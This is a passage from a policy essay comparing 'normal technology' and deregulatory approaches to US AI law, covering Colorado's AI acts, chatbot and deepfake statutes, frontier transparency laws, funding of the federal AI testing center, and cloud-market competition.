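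In hiring, the evidence of discrimination is usually statistical. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, federal law can prohibit a practice that disproportionately excludes a protected group, even unintentionally, unless the employer can justify it. A rejected applicant cannot see the pattern because the employer and the software company hold the records.

Derek Mobley sued Workday in 2023, saying that employers using its screening software had turned him down for more than 100 jobs. A federal judge in California allowed the case to proceed in 2024 on the theory that Workday might have acted as the employers' agent, and in 2025 she let other applicants aged 40 and over seek to join. Existing law could therefore apply to a software company. But more than two years after Mobley sued, the court had not decided whether the software discriminated.

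Existing law also protects people only if someone enforces it. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to make disparate-impact cases a low priority. Private lawsuits remain possible, but victims cannot sue over discrimination they cannot detect. Anyone who tells the states to rely on federal civil rights law has to explain who will investigate those cases.

In *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation*, a paper for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Haykel (2025) accepts that consumer law covers many harms but argues that AI may need some targeted rules, such as clearer liability. Illinois passed a modest law of this kind in 2024. It bars employers from using AI that discriminates against protected groups or uses zip codes as a proxy for them, and it requires employers to tell workers when they use AI in employment decisions. Much of this restates civil rights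 law, but the notice requirement gives workers a reason to ask questions.

### Colorado's two AI acts

The Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) was more ambitious. According to the official summary, it would have required developers and deployers (businesses that use the systems, such as employers or banks) of "high-risk" systems to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Courts would have presumed that a company had used reasonable care if it followed certain procedures, including risk programs and annual reviews.

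Governor Jared Polis signed the act in May 2024 but objected that it regulated results "regardless of intent" and would create a complex compliance regime. He also asked Congress to override such state laws. Reason Foundation's *Governor Polis signed Colorado’s restrictive AI law but supports a federal moratorium* describes a 2025 bill that would have narrowed the act and exempted many small businesses. Legislators shelved the bill and later that year delayed the act until June 2026.

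Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's AI act in April 2026, and the federal government soon moved to join the suit. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reports that this was the government's first intervention in a case against a state AI law. The Justice Department (2026) argued that the act violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional disparities while exempting discrimination meant to increase diversity. This argument differs from the claim that existing law is enough. Federal employment law also restricts unintentional disparities, so a deregulator who relies on civil rights law needs a doctrine close to the one the department attacked.

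A court order paused the Colorado AI Act on April 27. On May 14 Polis signed the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which replaced the act. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) traces the change to a bipartisan committee and to wider concern about overregulation, including in the Trump administration's campaign against state AI laws.

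| | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| **Covers** | AI that makes an important decision about a person, or is a substantial factor in one | Software that uses personal data and affects such a decision in more than a minor way |
| **Main duty** | Reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Notices, explanations and records |
| **Impact assessments** | Expected of deployers | None |
| **After an unfavorable decision** | Chance to correct data, and an appeal to a person if technically feasible | Explanation within 30 days, chance to correct data, and human review if commercially reasonable |
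| **Enforcement** | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, usually after 60 days to fix the problem |
| **Status in December 2026** | Never went into operation | Due to start on January 1, 2027 |

That start date could slip because of xAI's lawsuit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

The new act no longer requires companies to prevent discrimination, a change that DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) describes as a retreat. But discrimination remains illegal, and the act makes the existing ban easier to use. In a lawsuit under the state's discrimination laws, the court divides fault between the developer and the deployer. The developer is liable only if the deployer used the software as the developer intended or advertised. Generally, neither can use a contract to shift liability for its own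 discrimination to the other.

An employer that uses a résumé-ranking tool as advertised could therefore share the blame with the tool's maker, but one that ranks applicants with a tool meant for sorting sales leads would bear the blame alone. The act's supporters argued that someone who loses a job or a home because of automated software should "know what criteria went into that decision" and be able to correct mistakes, according to Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*.

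The act would do little for the family in the sepsis example because it exempts most hospital uses other than employment decisions. Hospitals do have to give patients a general notice that they use advanced technologies.

Enforcement also has little funding. The legislature gave the state's Department of Law $46,190 for the first budget year, assuming that it would need one additional employee for about two days a week. The department can also use its existing staff. People cannot sue under the act if a company fails to notify them, and someone who never gets a notice may not know to complain. From 2028, the attorney general must report each year how many cases the office brought and how many companies it gave time to correct violations. These reports would provide some of the evidence that Narayanan and Kapoor want, although low numbers could mean either that companies obeyed or that nobody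 checked.

The attorney general has to finish the detailed rules by January 1. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) wrote for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that companies needed at least twelve months after that. The attorney general's office had promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw objected that the promise was vague and not binding. EPIC, a privacy group, and two other consumer organizations asked for stronger rules.

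### The trouble with "high-risk" categories

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that calling a whole field such as insurance or hiring "high-risk" may be a "category error", because risk can vary more between tasks in one field than between fields. An insurer might use AI to read scanned forms or to reject claims. If the law treats both uses as dangerous, the insurer may give up a harmless improvement. Classifying whole fields may also put a new task in the wrong category before anyone understands it.

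This criticism applies only partly to Colorado's first act. Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered systems in eight fields, from education to legal services, but only if they played a substantial part in a decision. The larger problem was that it imposed much the same procedures on every system it covered. A program that screened applicants for a summer job needed an impact assessment, and so did one that decided who could get a mortgage.

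The 2026 act focuses more on tasks. It drops legal services from the list of fields and excludes routine scheduling, spell-checking, and tools that only summarize or organize information for a person to review. The exclusion for summaries could be too broad, because a summary that leaves out an applicant's best job may influence a manager as much as a low score would.

Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against making the developer of a general-purpose model responsible for uses the developer cannot foresee. Colorado now exempts a general chatbot if nobody intends or markets it for important decisions and its terms of use forbid using it for them. A developer can easily add such a term, and it may not stop an employer from pasting résumés into the chatbot, but the employer would still be liable for any discrimination.

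Their third warning is against laws that divide decisions into automated and not automated, because this discourages companies from trying new ways for humans to oversee AI. California's rules on automated decisions, which also take effect on January 1, make a similar distinction. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that they cover only systems that substantially replace human judgment. A review counts as human involvement only if the reviewer understands the output, analyzes it with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. A business that carefully checked every tenth decision would probably get no credit for the other nine. Colorado has the opposite weakness, since a deployer owes the same notices whether its human reviewers are excellent or careless.

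Deregulators make similar criticisms of broad categories. R Street used Colorado's flaws to argue for relying on existing law and for a national policy that would limit state rules, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor write that their examples are not arguments against regulation. By inference, they should prefer Colorado's second act to both the first act and a simple repeal, and should want to give it more staff. It is much less clear whether they would have preferred the first act to no act.

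A strict deregulator would probably choose repeal. Someone who cares mainly about beating China has little direct interest in how Colorado landlords screen tenants, but the Justice Department connected the two. One of its officials said that success in the AI race depends on "removing barriers to innovation and adoption".

### Companion chatbots and minors

A chatbot can harm a teenager who confides in it without anyone making a decision about them, so laws on automated decisions offer no protection. California's SB 243, in force since January 1, 2026, applies to companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs through humanlike conversation. Operators must make clear that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person might be misled, and must have a protocol for responding to talk of suicide. For users they know are minors, they must also suggest a break at least every three hours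 and take steps to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images. An injured user can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

New York has required operators of AI companions since November 2025 to have a protocol for responding to suicidal users and to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a person. Colorado passed its Conversational Artificial Intelligence Services Act in 2026, and the attorney general's October draft included rules for it. The business and consumer groups that disagreed about the rules on automated decisions also disagreed about the conversational AI rules.

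One lawsuit offers some support for relying on existing law. Megan Garcia's fourteen-year-old son died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. She sued under ordinary theories such as product liability and negligence, and in May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of her claims to proceed. The parties settled in January 2026, so no appeals court decided whether a chatbot is a product. Lawsuits like hers also come too late to prevent a death, which a protocol for responding to suicidal users might do.

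These laws seem to fit the normal-technology program well, because the harm is real and the duties apply to a product in use. Thierer's past preference for labeling and education suggests that he could accept the disclosures more easily than the private lawsuits. Neither camp should be confident that the rules work. A lonely teenager may ignore a reminder that appears every three hours, and a company that has duties only to users it knows are minors has a reason not to ask users' ages. Checking everyone's age would close that gap, but adults would lose some privacy.

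The category problem also arises here, because people confide in general-purpose assistants as well as in products sold as companions. A law limited to companion products would miss many vulnerable users, but one that covers any chatbot that can act as a friend may burden a homework tool that people seldom use that way.

### Sexual deepfakes

The federal Take It Down Act of May 2025 is a clear example of regulating a use of AI. It makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of a person without consent, including realistic fakes made with AI. Penalties reach two years in prison when the victim is an adult and three when the victim is a minor. Since May 19, 2026, social media platforms and similar sites have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission enforces that duty.

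Before the Take It Down Act, many state laws on intimate images did not clearly cover fakes, and Section 230 largely shielded the websites that hosted them. Senator Ted Cruz, who introduced the act with Senator Amy Klobuchar, also supported a moratorium on state AI laws. A politician can therefore support a strong federal law against one AI harm while trying to stop states from addressing others.

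Narayanan and Kapoor's argument allows for such a law, as Ohm observed, but this one has a drawback that both camps should take seriously. A site with 48 hours to respond may remove a lawful image because deleting it is safer than investigating. Civil liberties groups warned that people could use false complaints to silence critics. A penalty for knowingly false requests and a quick way to restore lawful images would help.

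Minnesota went further and banned "nudification" technology, which makes a clothed person in a photo appear naked. xAI asked a federal court to block the ban, but the judge refused, finding that the balance of interests "weighs heavily in favor of the state", according to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*. The decision was not a final ruling on whether the ban is constitutional.

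Banning an app that only undresses people in images is hardly different from banning that use. A general image generator is a harder case, because its developer has to restrict what the product can do for everyone. Narayanan and Kapoor's warning about unforeseeable uses barely applies here, since any developer can foresee that some users will try to undress people. They could probably support requiring safeguards in the product while remaining wary of a ban on publishing any model that someone might modify for this purpose.

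### Transparency laws for frontier developers

After the fight over SB 1047, states turned from liability toward transparency for frontier developers, the companies that make the most capable general-purpose models (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The main results are California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Both set the training threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 arithmetic operations, according to the newsletter Roko's Basilisk.

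California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks, and a report when they release a new frontier model. They must also tell the state's emergency services office about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law protects whistleblowers but does not let the state block a release.

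Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes that brought it closer to SB 53. The amended law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an oversight office in New York's Department of Financial Services. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* reports that legislators in Michigan, Massachusetts and Illinois are considering similar bills.

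*Mapping AI Policy* (2026), a working paper from the Institute for Law & AI, sorts policies by the harm they address. By that measure, these laws fit poorly with a promise to regulate only concrete harms, because they address catastrophes that have not happened and apply to developers rather than to people who misuse a model. But the normal-technology program includes mandatory transparency for developers, so "regulate uses, not models" oversimplifies it.

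Supporters of light regulation disagree. Ball's proposal also requires developers to disclose information. *NY's AI laws won't work. We need a national framework*, an opinion article, objects that both states intrude on questions about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons that Congress should decide. Such weapons are a national problem, and one set of disclosures would be cheaper than several. That is a good reason for Congress to pass a transparency law, though it does less to justify having no such law until then.

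Consumer protection law could already punish a developer that lied about its safety practices, but a company could avoid that risk by publishing nothing. SB 53 closes this gap by requiring publication, and it also makes it illegal for a developer to violate its own published plan. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company at the law's $500 million threshold and a far smaller share for the largest companies.

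Because each company writes its own plan, it also has considerable control over what the state can enforce. If it promises to run a particular test before every release, officials can check whether it did. If it promises only to use "appropriate" tests, officials need enough expertise to argue about what was appropriate, which gives the company a reason to choose the vaguer wording.

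## State capacity and the distribution of power

California's transparency law works only if the state employs people who can tell a serious safety test from an empty one. Most of the normal-technology program also needs state capacity, which is a government's ability to carry out its policies and depends on staff, expertise, money and workable procedures. One agency could license the few companies that train the most advanced models, but resilience involves thousands of hospitals, school districts, water utilities and laboratories, most of which have never dealt with an AI regulator.

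### What resilience demands of a government

In their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor write that Congress would have to pass laws and provide money. Agencies would have to cooperate, build early warning systems, and quickly share what they learn with the organizations that must defend themselves. They add that the federal government "isn't exactly well known for being competent" at these tasks.

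If an AI system finds a flaw in the software that controls a hospital's infusion pumps, someone has to confirm the flaw, the manufacturer has to write a fix, and every hospital that owns the pumps has to install it. A large hospital group has a security team that reads such warnings the day they arrive, but a rural hospital may have only one technician, who also has other duties. The warning will do little good there unless someone pays for more help.

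President Trump's June 2 order created a clearinghouse for such warnings but provided no new money for rural hospitals. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the main federal agency that helps hospitals and local governments protect their networks, had lost about a third of its staff in 2025 through buyouts, layoffs and resignations.

Governments also need the capacity to use AI themselves. In the original 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor warn against moving too fast, as New York City did with a poorly tested chatbot that told businesses to break the law. But they think excessive caution is also harmful. Tax and welfare rules are so complicated that people already ask commercial chatbots to explain them. If governments offer nothing better, private companies end up performing a basic government function with less accountability.

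### Fewer procedures or less government

Narayanan and Kapoor blame part of the problem on "veto points" and "creeping proceduralism". They take the second complaint from the legal scholar Nicholas Bagley, whose *The Procedure Fetish* (2019) defines proceduralism as all the formal legal obstacles an agency must get past to complete an action.

Suppose a health agency wants hospitals to report failures of AI tools. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, an agency that asks ten or more organizations the same questions generally has to publish the questions for 60 days of comment, then for another 30, and get approval from the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs. To make the reports compulsory, the agency usually also has to write a regulation, which has its own comment period and may face a lawsuit. Each step has a sensible purpose, but together they can take years, and the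 AI tools will have changed by then.

Bagley argues that these burdens accumulate. Every procedure uses staff time, and the same few managers have to approve each stage of many projects. He reported that about four dozen people in the White House office reviewed between 415 and 831 significant agency actions a year. About one in three court challenges to agency actions succeeded on some ground, so agencies spent time preparing for lawsuits or chose weaker rules to avoid them. Delay also gives opponents time to lobby or to wait for an election.

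Opponents of regulation understand well that adding procedures reduces it. Bagley describes Republican bills such as the Regulatory Accountability Act, which would have required an oral hearing with cross-examination before an agency could adopt a high-impact rule. He asks why people who want more regulation do not try to remove procedures, if adding them so clearly produces less. In *The Procedure Fetish*, his summary of the article for Notice & Comment, he wrote that his main targets were his friends on the left, who he feared were helping people who want to "strangle the administrative state".

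Wanting fewer procedures is different from wanting less government. Deregulators want to remove duties from companies, while Bagley wants to remove procedural requirements from the agencies that supervise them, which might lead those agencies to regulate more. Slogans about cutting red tape can refer to either goal. According to the Niskanen Center, "abundance" liberals such as Ezra Klein and Jennifer Pahlka, who want government to build and deliver more, have embraced Bagley's argument.

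Other scholars think Bagley exaggerates the bias. Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule point out that agencies must also justify repealing a rule. In *State Farm* (1983), for example, the Supreme Court rejected the Reagan administration's repeal of a car safety requirement. Bagley replies that a body of law built on distrust of the state will, on balance, help people who want the state to do less. Two other researchers counted federal regulations over several decades and found that agencies still issued them at a brisk pace. Bagley answers that the delays mostly affect rules with large economic consequences, and that an agency may issue many weak rules in place of a few strong ones. The count cannot resolve this disagreement because it omits rules that agencies never attempted.

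Bagley wrote in 2019 that Trump was temporary and administrative law was not, but Trump returned to office in 2025. Bagley's proposal to reduce procedures carries the risk of also making it easier for an administration to repeal rules or punish a company. The June 12, 2026 order against Anthropic, which came without public reasons, is an example.

Narayanan and Kapoor count bypassing normal lawmaking as one mark of an extraordinary intervention, so they cannot want agencies to be free of all constraint. They could consistently favor dropping a second comment period while keeping the duty to publish reasons and the right to appeal. Bagley notes that Congress and the president can still restrain an agency that has few procedures to follow, but this protection is weak when the agency is acting on the president's orders.

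### The federal AI testing center

The federal office most directly responsible for testing advanced AI is a small part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. The Biden administration created it as the AI Safety Institute, and in June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that the office would pay more attention to the potential of commercial AI but continue to evaluate safety and vulnerabilities.

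It has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, reflecting Trump's campaign to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". In *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*, Hendrix (2026) recounts how the homeland security secretary corrected a reporter's use of "AI" at a briefing about a nationwide halt to flights.

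The center's duties are more practical than its name suggests. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests of "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It also assesses foreign systems for back doors, helps industry write voluntary standards, and represents the United States in opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. A deregulator could support nearly all of this. The normal-technology program needs more, because none of these duties involves checking how AI performs in hospitals or hiring. For example, the center could test a model for hacking ability without finding out that a sepsis tool built on that model misses most cases.

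The center has little money even for its current duties. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that Congress gave it up to $10 million for fiscal 2026. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, puts the available total at about $15 million, because the center also received a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from a federal technology fund. IFP also estimated how much the center would need to do a minimal version of its job and how much to do it well. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a memo from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), estimated the cost of a larger center with its own high-security computing facilities. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a point of comparison.

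| Budget | Amount per year |
|---|---|
| Appropriation for fiscal 2026 | Up to $10 million |
| Funds available in fiscal 2026, with the loan | About $15 million |
| House bill, fiscal 2027 to 2032 | $20 million |
| IFP's minimal center | $26 million |
| IFP's well-equipped center | $84 million |
| FAS's enlarged center | $67–155 million, plus $155–275 million to set up |
| British institute | £66 million |

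The House science committee approved the bill unanimously in June 2026. Its sponsor, California Republican Jay Obernolte, called the bill's $20 million a year "insufficient." He proposed raising it to $100 million and lifting the cap on how many critical technical experts the center could hire, but withdrew both proposals. He said that nobody yet knew the right numbers, and the committee's chairman promised to work on the funding before the bill went further.

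Comparisons with Britain vary. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts the British institute's budget at about eight times the American center's, while Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says the institute has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. The loan probably explains most of the difference, because £66 million (about $88 million at $1.33 to the pound) is nearly nine times $10 million but just under six times $15 million.

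The extra money seems to produce results. Transformer found that OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities that the British testers discovered and none that the Americans did. This evidence is suggestive at best, because companies choose what to put in those documents and the American center may have reported flaws privately.

The center has also had trouble keeping a leader. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days, according to ABC News. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that the head of NIST, Arvind Raman, would fill in. The center still had no permanent director in November.

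By then the center's independence was in question. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the center to the White House. The following month, two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics feared politics would influence the findings, or officials would soften them to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president might bring the center more attention and money.

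ABC News also reported that the center had stopped publishing its research, and that Congress began asking in August why the center's reports on the safety of certain AI systems no longer appeared. However, NIST has published an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. It has also continued to post guidance from the center, including advice on handling incidents during AI training and a draft on measuring how much AI helps people carry out a task, open for comment until February 2027. Companies can use this guidance to test their own products, but it does not give the public the results.

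Federal support for research outside the center is mixed. The government promised $5 billion for AI in science, but overall federal science funding was set to fall in 2027 (Kovac, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, 2026). Zoe Lofgren, who opposed SB 1047 and expects to lead the House science committee after the midterm elections, wants to resist the administration's research cuts (FedScoop, *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’*, 2026).

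The government has also invested some money in AI research. Kelley (2026) reported in *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure* that the foundation launched a center in September to give more researchers access to computing power. The House committee also voted 29–0 to make permanent the National AI Research Resource, a 2024 pilot that shares computing power and data with researchers and students. Obernolte argued that without it, advanced research might take place only inside large companies. A supporter of the normal-technology program would agree but would also want money for studying how AI fails in use, because a general increase in AI research does not guarantee such studies.

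### If nobody pays for resilience

Suppose a senator votes against a licensing bill because she prefers resilience, and votes for a $500 million fund to protect rural hospitals from cyberattacks. A second senator, who favors deregulation, votes against both. If both bills fail, the country gets the outcome the second senator wanted. The first senator had better reasons for opposing licensing, but rural hospitals still go without the protection the fund would have provided.

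This is a serious problem for Narayanan and Kapoor, and they concede the main fact behind it. In May 2026 they called the federal government's record on resilience "underwhelming". Their example of progress was a letter from members of Congress asking for better coordination on cyber risks, and they noted that it was only a letter. They also understand why restrictions on AI companies look attractive by comparison. A president can impose some of them alone, for instance by using the Defense Production Act, and the burden falls on the companies that create the risk.

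They reply that countries would still need resilience, because restrictions would delay attacks by a few months at most. A country that did nothing in that time would face the same attacks with the same weak defenses, and a breakthrough that made training much cheaper could end the delay. They also argue that better ordinary policymaking would help with the next dangerous technology after AI, whereas a restriction on AI models would not.

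This is a good case against relying on licensing alone, but it does not show that a country without resilience is better off without licensing too. Delay has some value even if nobody prepares, since a three-month wait means three fewer months of attacks with a new capability. Narayanan and Kapoor allow that restricting access to advanced systems "might be helpful in the short run". They could support a short, fixed delay that comes with funding for defenders, which would answer the objection better than a promise that government will improve.

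A stronger answer would be that licensing also needs state capacity. A licensing office with $10 million a year and no permanent director would probably approve whatever companies sent it or hold up harmless products for months.

Even so, licensing is easier to fund. The Food and Drug Administration gets nearly half of its budget from fees, mostly from the companies it regulates, and an AI licensing office could do the same, whereas a rural hospital cannot pay for its own rescue. Fees might make the office dependent on the industry, but Congress would not have to find the money every year.

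Support for the budget is therefore a better test of the normal-technology position than opposition to licensing. The unanimous committee vote for a $20 million center does not separate the two camps, because the sum was small. Leading the Future and Public First together spent more on a single House primary in New York. A vote on Obernolte's $100 million would have been a stronger test.

### Two meanings of decentralization

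State capacity can also concentrate power. A well-funded testing center that reports to the White House would give the president more control over AI companies, which neither camp claims to want. Both camps praise decentralization but often mean different things by it.

Sacks made the best-known accelerationist case for dispersing power through competition in his post of August 9, 2025, which Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* quotes at length. He wrote that five major American companies were "vigorously competing" and that the country had so far avoided a monopoly that would put "all power and control in a single entity". He expected that many smaller companies would build specialized products on top of the general models, and that people would still have to set the goals and check the results.

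Lichtenberg (2025), in *Trump’s AI czar plants flag in ‘doomer’ debate*, noted that it was unclear which five companies Sacks meant and listed eight that were working on advanced AI. The exact number matters less than what would keep it from shrinking. Sacks admitted that the situation could change, but he proposed nothing in the post to stop two of the five from merging or one from buying the others' suppliers.

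A market that is open to newcomers can close to them within a few years. Axios observed that early leaders in technology can lose to companies that do not exist yet, as older search engines lost to Google. That is a fair reason not to panic about today's leaders. But Google then dominated search for two decades, and in 2024 a federal judge ruled that it had maintained its monopoly illegally.

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to disperse power deliberately. Their 2025 essay calls for competition, open-weight models and several regulators. It also ranks who could control an AI system once it is in use, from most to least centralized: governments, model developers, companies that build applications, organizations that deploy them, and individual users. Narayanan and Kapoor think nonproliferation pushes control toward governments, while resilience usually places it as close to individual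 users as possible.

Narayanan and Kapoor object to several practices that keep users from deciding what an AI system may do, such as deleting capabilities from a model because they could also do harm, or preventing other developers from adapting it. Suppose a hospital uses AI to draft discharge instructions. The model's developer might block questions about opioid doses everywhere because some people would misuse the answers, whereas the hospital's pharmacists could allow those questions for staff and log them. Narayanan and Kapoor also object to developers running "AI organizations" of cooperating agents alongside ordinary institutions instead of putting the agents to work inside them.

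Having five competing companies would not necessarily give the hospital this control, because all five might block the same questions. But control near the bottom also means relying on people who may be careless or overworked, and some users are criminals. Narayanan and Kapoor allow for exceptions, but they do not explain in any detail how to recognize one.

Their wish for several regulators also conflicts with their complaint about veto points. If four agencies must all approve a hospital's AI tool, each is a veto point. If each can instead investigate the tool independently, the hospital may have to answer the same questions four times, but no single agency can suppress a problem. The program is more consistent if it spreads the power to act while limiting the power to block. It would still need expert staff at four agencies, which costs more than staffing one.

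### Open-weight models as competition policy

The two camps' policies are closest on open-weight models, which both support. A company that can download a capable model does not have to accept a large developer's prices or rules, and it can keep its data on its own machines. Narayanan and Kapoor also value open models for safety research and as protection against single points of failure.

Sacks estimated that open models offered 80 to 90 percent of the capability of the best systems at 10 to 20 percent of the cost, which would appeal to customers who cared more about customization and control than about having the latest model. He also said that China had "gone all-in on open source" and that he wanted more American companies to compete in that field. Other accelerationists have different reasons for supporting open models. The founders of e/acc distrust any central control of technology,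 and venture capitalists such as Andreessen invest in startups that would otherwise have to pay a larger rival for every query.

The agreement may break down over a Chinese open model like GLM-5.2. If a county hospital can run a good Chinese model cheaply, a supporter of the normal-technology program would count that as competition and mainly ask whether the model is safe to use. Someone who backs open models to beat China has a reason to keep the hospital from using it at all. They might also oppose American open models if Chinese companies gained more from them than American companies did.

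Open models also depend on companies that may stop releasing them. Sacks praised Meta for its contribution, but less than two weeks earlier Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had written that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". A government that wanted open models to promote competition could fund some itself or require publicly funded projects to release their weights, but Sacks suggests neither in his post.

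A small open-weight model may run on a hospital's own machine, but the largest need racks of expensive chips, which most organizations rent. In that case, open weights reduce the model developer's power and may increase the power of the company that rents out the chips.

### The cloud companies

Asad Ramzanali of Vanderbilt University has looked most closely at that second kind of power from a normal-technology starting point. In a short talk, *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology* (2025), he divides the AI industry into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. He thinks policymakers argue too much about the first and last, for example about chip exports and deepfakes, and neglect the cloud, where Amazon, Microsoft and Google together have about two-thirds of the market.

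The three companies also operate in the other layers. They design chips, build models, sell applications, and invest in AI developers, sometimes in return for a share of revenue or an exclusive contract. Microsoft was for years OpenAI's exclusive cloud supplier. Ramzanali says that when computing power was scarce, cloud companies gave the developers they invest in priority over startups. A startup with a better model may still lose because it cannot get the chips to run it. Sacks's five competitors could all be real rivals in models while depending on the same few cloud companies.

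Ramzanali recommends tools that governments have used on other networks and utilities:

- **Interoperability** requires companies to make their systems work together, so a customer could move its data and software from Amazon to Google without rebuilding them.
- **Non-discrimination** requires a company to offer comparable customers the same terms, so Microsoft could not put a startup behind a developer it partly owns.
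- **Structural separation** bars a company from owning businesses in certain other layers, so a cloud provider might have to sell its stake in a model developer.

Ramzanali compares cloud companies to railroads, which he says owned the tracks and once held 90 percent of the coal market. A mine that competed with a railroad's own mines had to ship its coal on that railroad. States passed laws against discriminatory prices, and the federal government followed in 1887. In 1906 Congress barred railroads from carrying most goods they had produced. Three years later the Supreme Court read that ban narrowly enough to let railroads carry coal from companies whose stock they owned. The history supports Ramzanali's claim that nondiscrimination and separation rules are ordinary tools, but it also suggests that separation is hard to enforce against companies with skilled lawyers.

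Each tool has drawbacks. Common technical standards can slow a company that has found a better design. A non-discrimination rule needs officials who can judge whether two customers are comparable when, for example, one has signed a ten-year contract and the other wants chips for a weekend. Structural separation could reduce investment, because cloud companies have paid for much of the computing power that independent AI developers use. Ramzanali offers separation only as a last resort and said he was still working out the trade-offs.

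Most deregulators would reject separation and probably non-discrimination too. Accelerationists are more divided. Andreessen lists monopolies as an enemy in his manifesto, and as a senator in 2024 Vance praised Lina Khan, who enforced antitrust law aggressively at the Federal Trade Commission under Biden. But accelerationists who think the United States must win a race with China may hesitate to break up the companies building American data centers.

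### Ohm's objection

In his June 2026 review for Jotwell, Paul Ohm agrees with much of what Narayanan and Kapoor say but thinks they rely too heavily on resilience. He wanted more attention paid to how AI strengthens "the already too-powerful". In his view, AI is likely to do runaway harm because a few investors will profit from it, and policymakers can address that cause now. He notes that in their 2024 book, *AI Snake Oil*, the pair refused to leave AI's future to the people currently in charge. He finds that in their later essays they propose milder steps, such as research funding, early warning systems and more competition.

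This is a little unfair as a description of what Narayanan and Kapoor worry about. In their 2025 essay, they list concentration of power and rising inequality among the risks that become "far more important than the catastrophic ones" if AI is a normal technology. They write that the most common danger comes from companies using AI for "extractive capitalistic practices", and that the defense is to prevent the concentration of power and resources. They also suggest considering taxing AI companies and forcing them to bargain with publishers, neither of which is especially mild.

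Ohm has a stronger case about remedies. The essay puts competition in the only group of resilience policies that it wants governments to pursue "cautiously", and it names open models as a means of promoting competition but doesn't mention mergers, exclusive contracts or cloud computing. The May 2026 essay addresses his concern even less. It concentrates on criminals and terrorists and recommends resilience partly because it imposes no costs on AI companies, but a policy without such costs is unlikely to take much power from them. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* does say that resilience should also cover more diffuse risks, but a society can become very good at absorbing shocks while the same few companies grow richer and more influential.

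Ramzanali's talk suggests that the gap comes from what Narayanan and Kapoor chose to write about, because he accepts their view of AI and proposes rules that would directly restrain the largest companies. Ohm's review proposes no rules. If Ohm wants to reduce the power of a few investors, he will need measures like Ramzanali's and an agency with the staff to enforce them.

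## The AI Action Plan of July 2025, provision by provision

The White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* on July 23, 2025, and it remains the Trump administration's fullest statement of AI policy. Its accelerationist introduction compares AI to the space race and predicts that whoever has the largest "AI ecosystem" will set the world's standards (annotated text in the Center for a New American Security's *Noteworthy*, 2025). The recommendations are more mixed. Some would repeal rules, but others would screen orders for synthetic DNA and retrain workers, which Narayanan and Kapoor also want.

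### How the plan came about

President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, a copy of part of the federal code, attributes the revocation to Executive Order 14148. People often credit it instead to Executive Order 14179, which Trump signed three days later. Order 14179 made it national policy to "sustain and enhance" American dominance in AI, according to Benton Institute's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. It gave senior officials, including the president's advisers on science, AI and national security, 180 days to write a plan.

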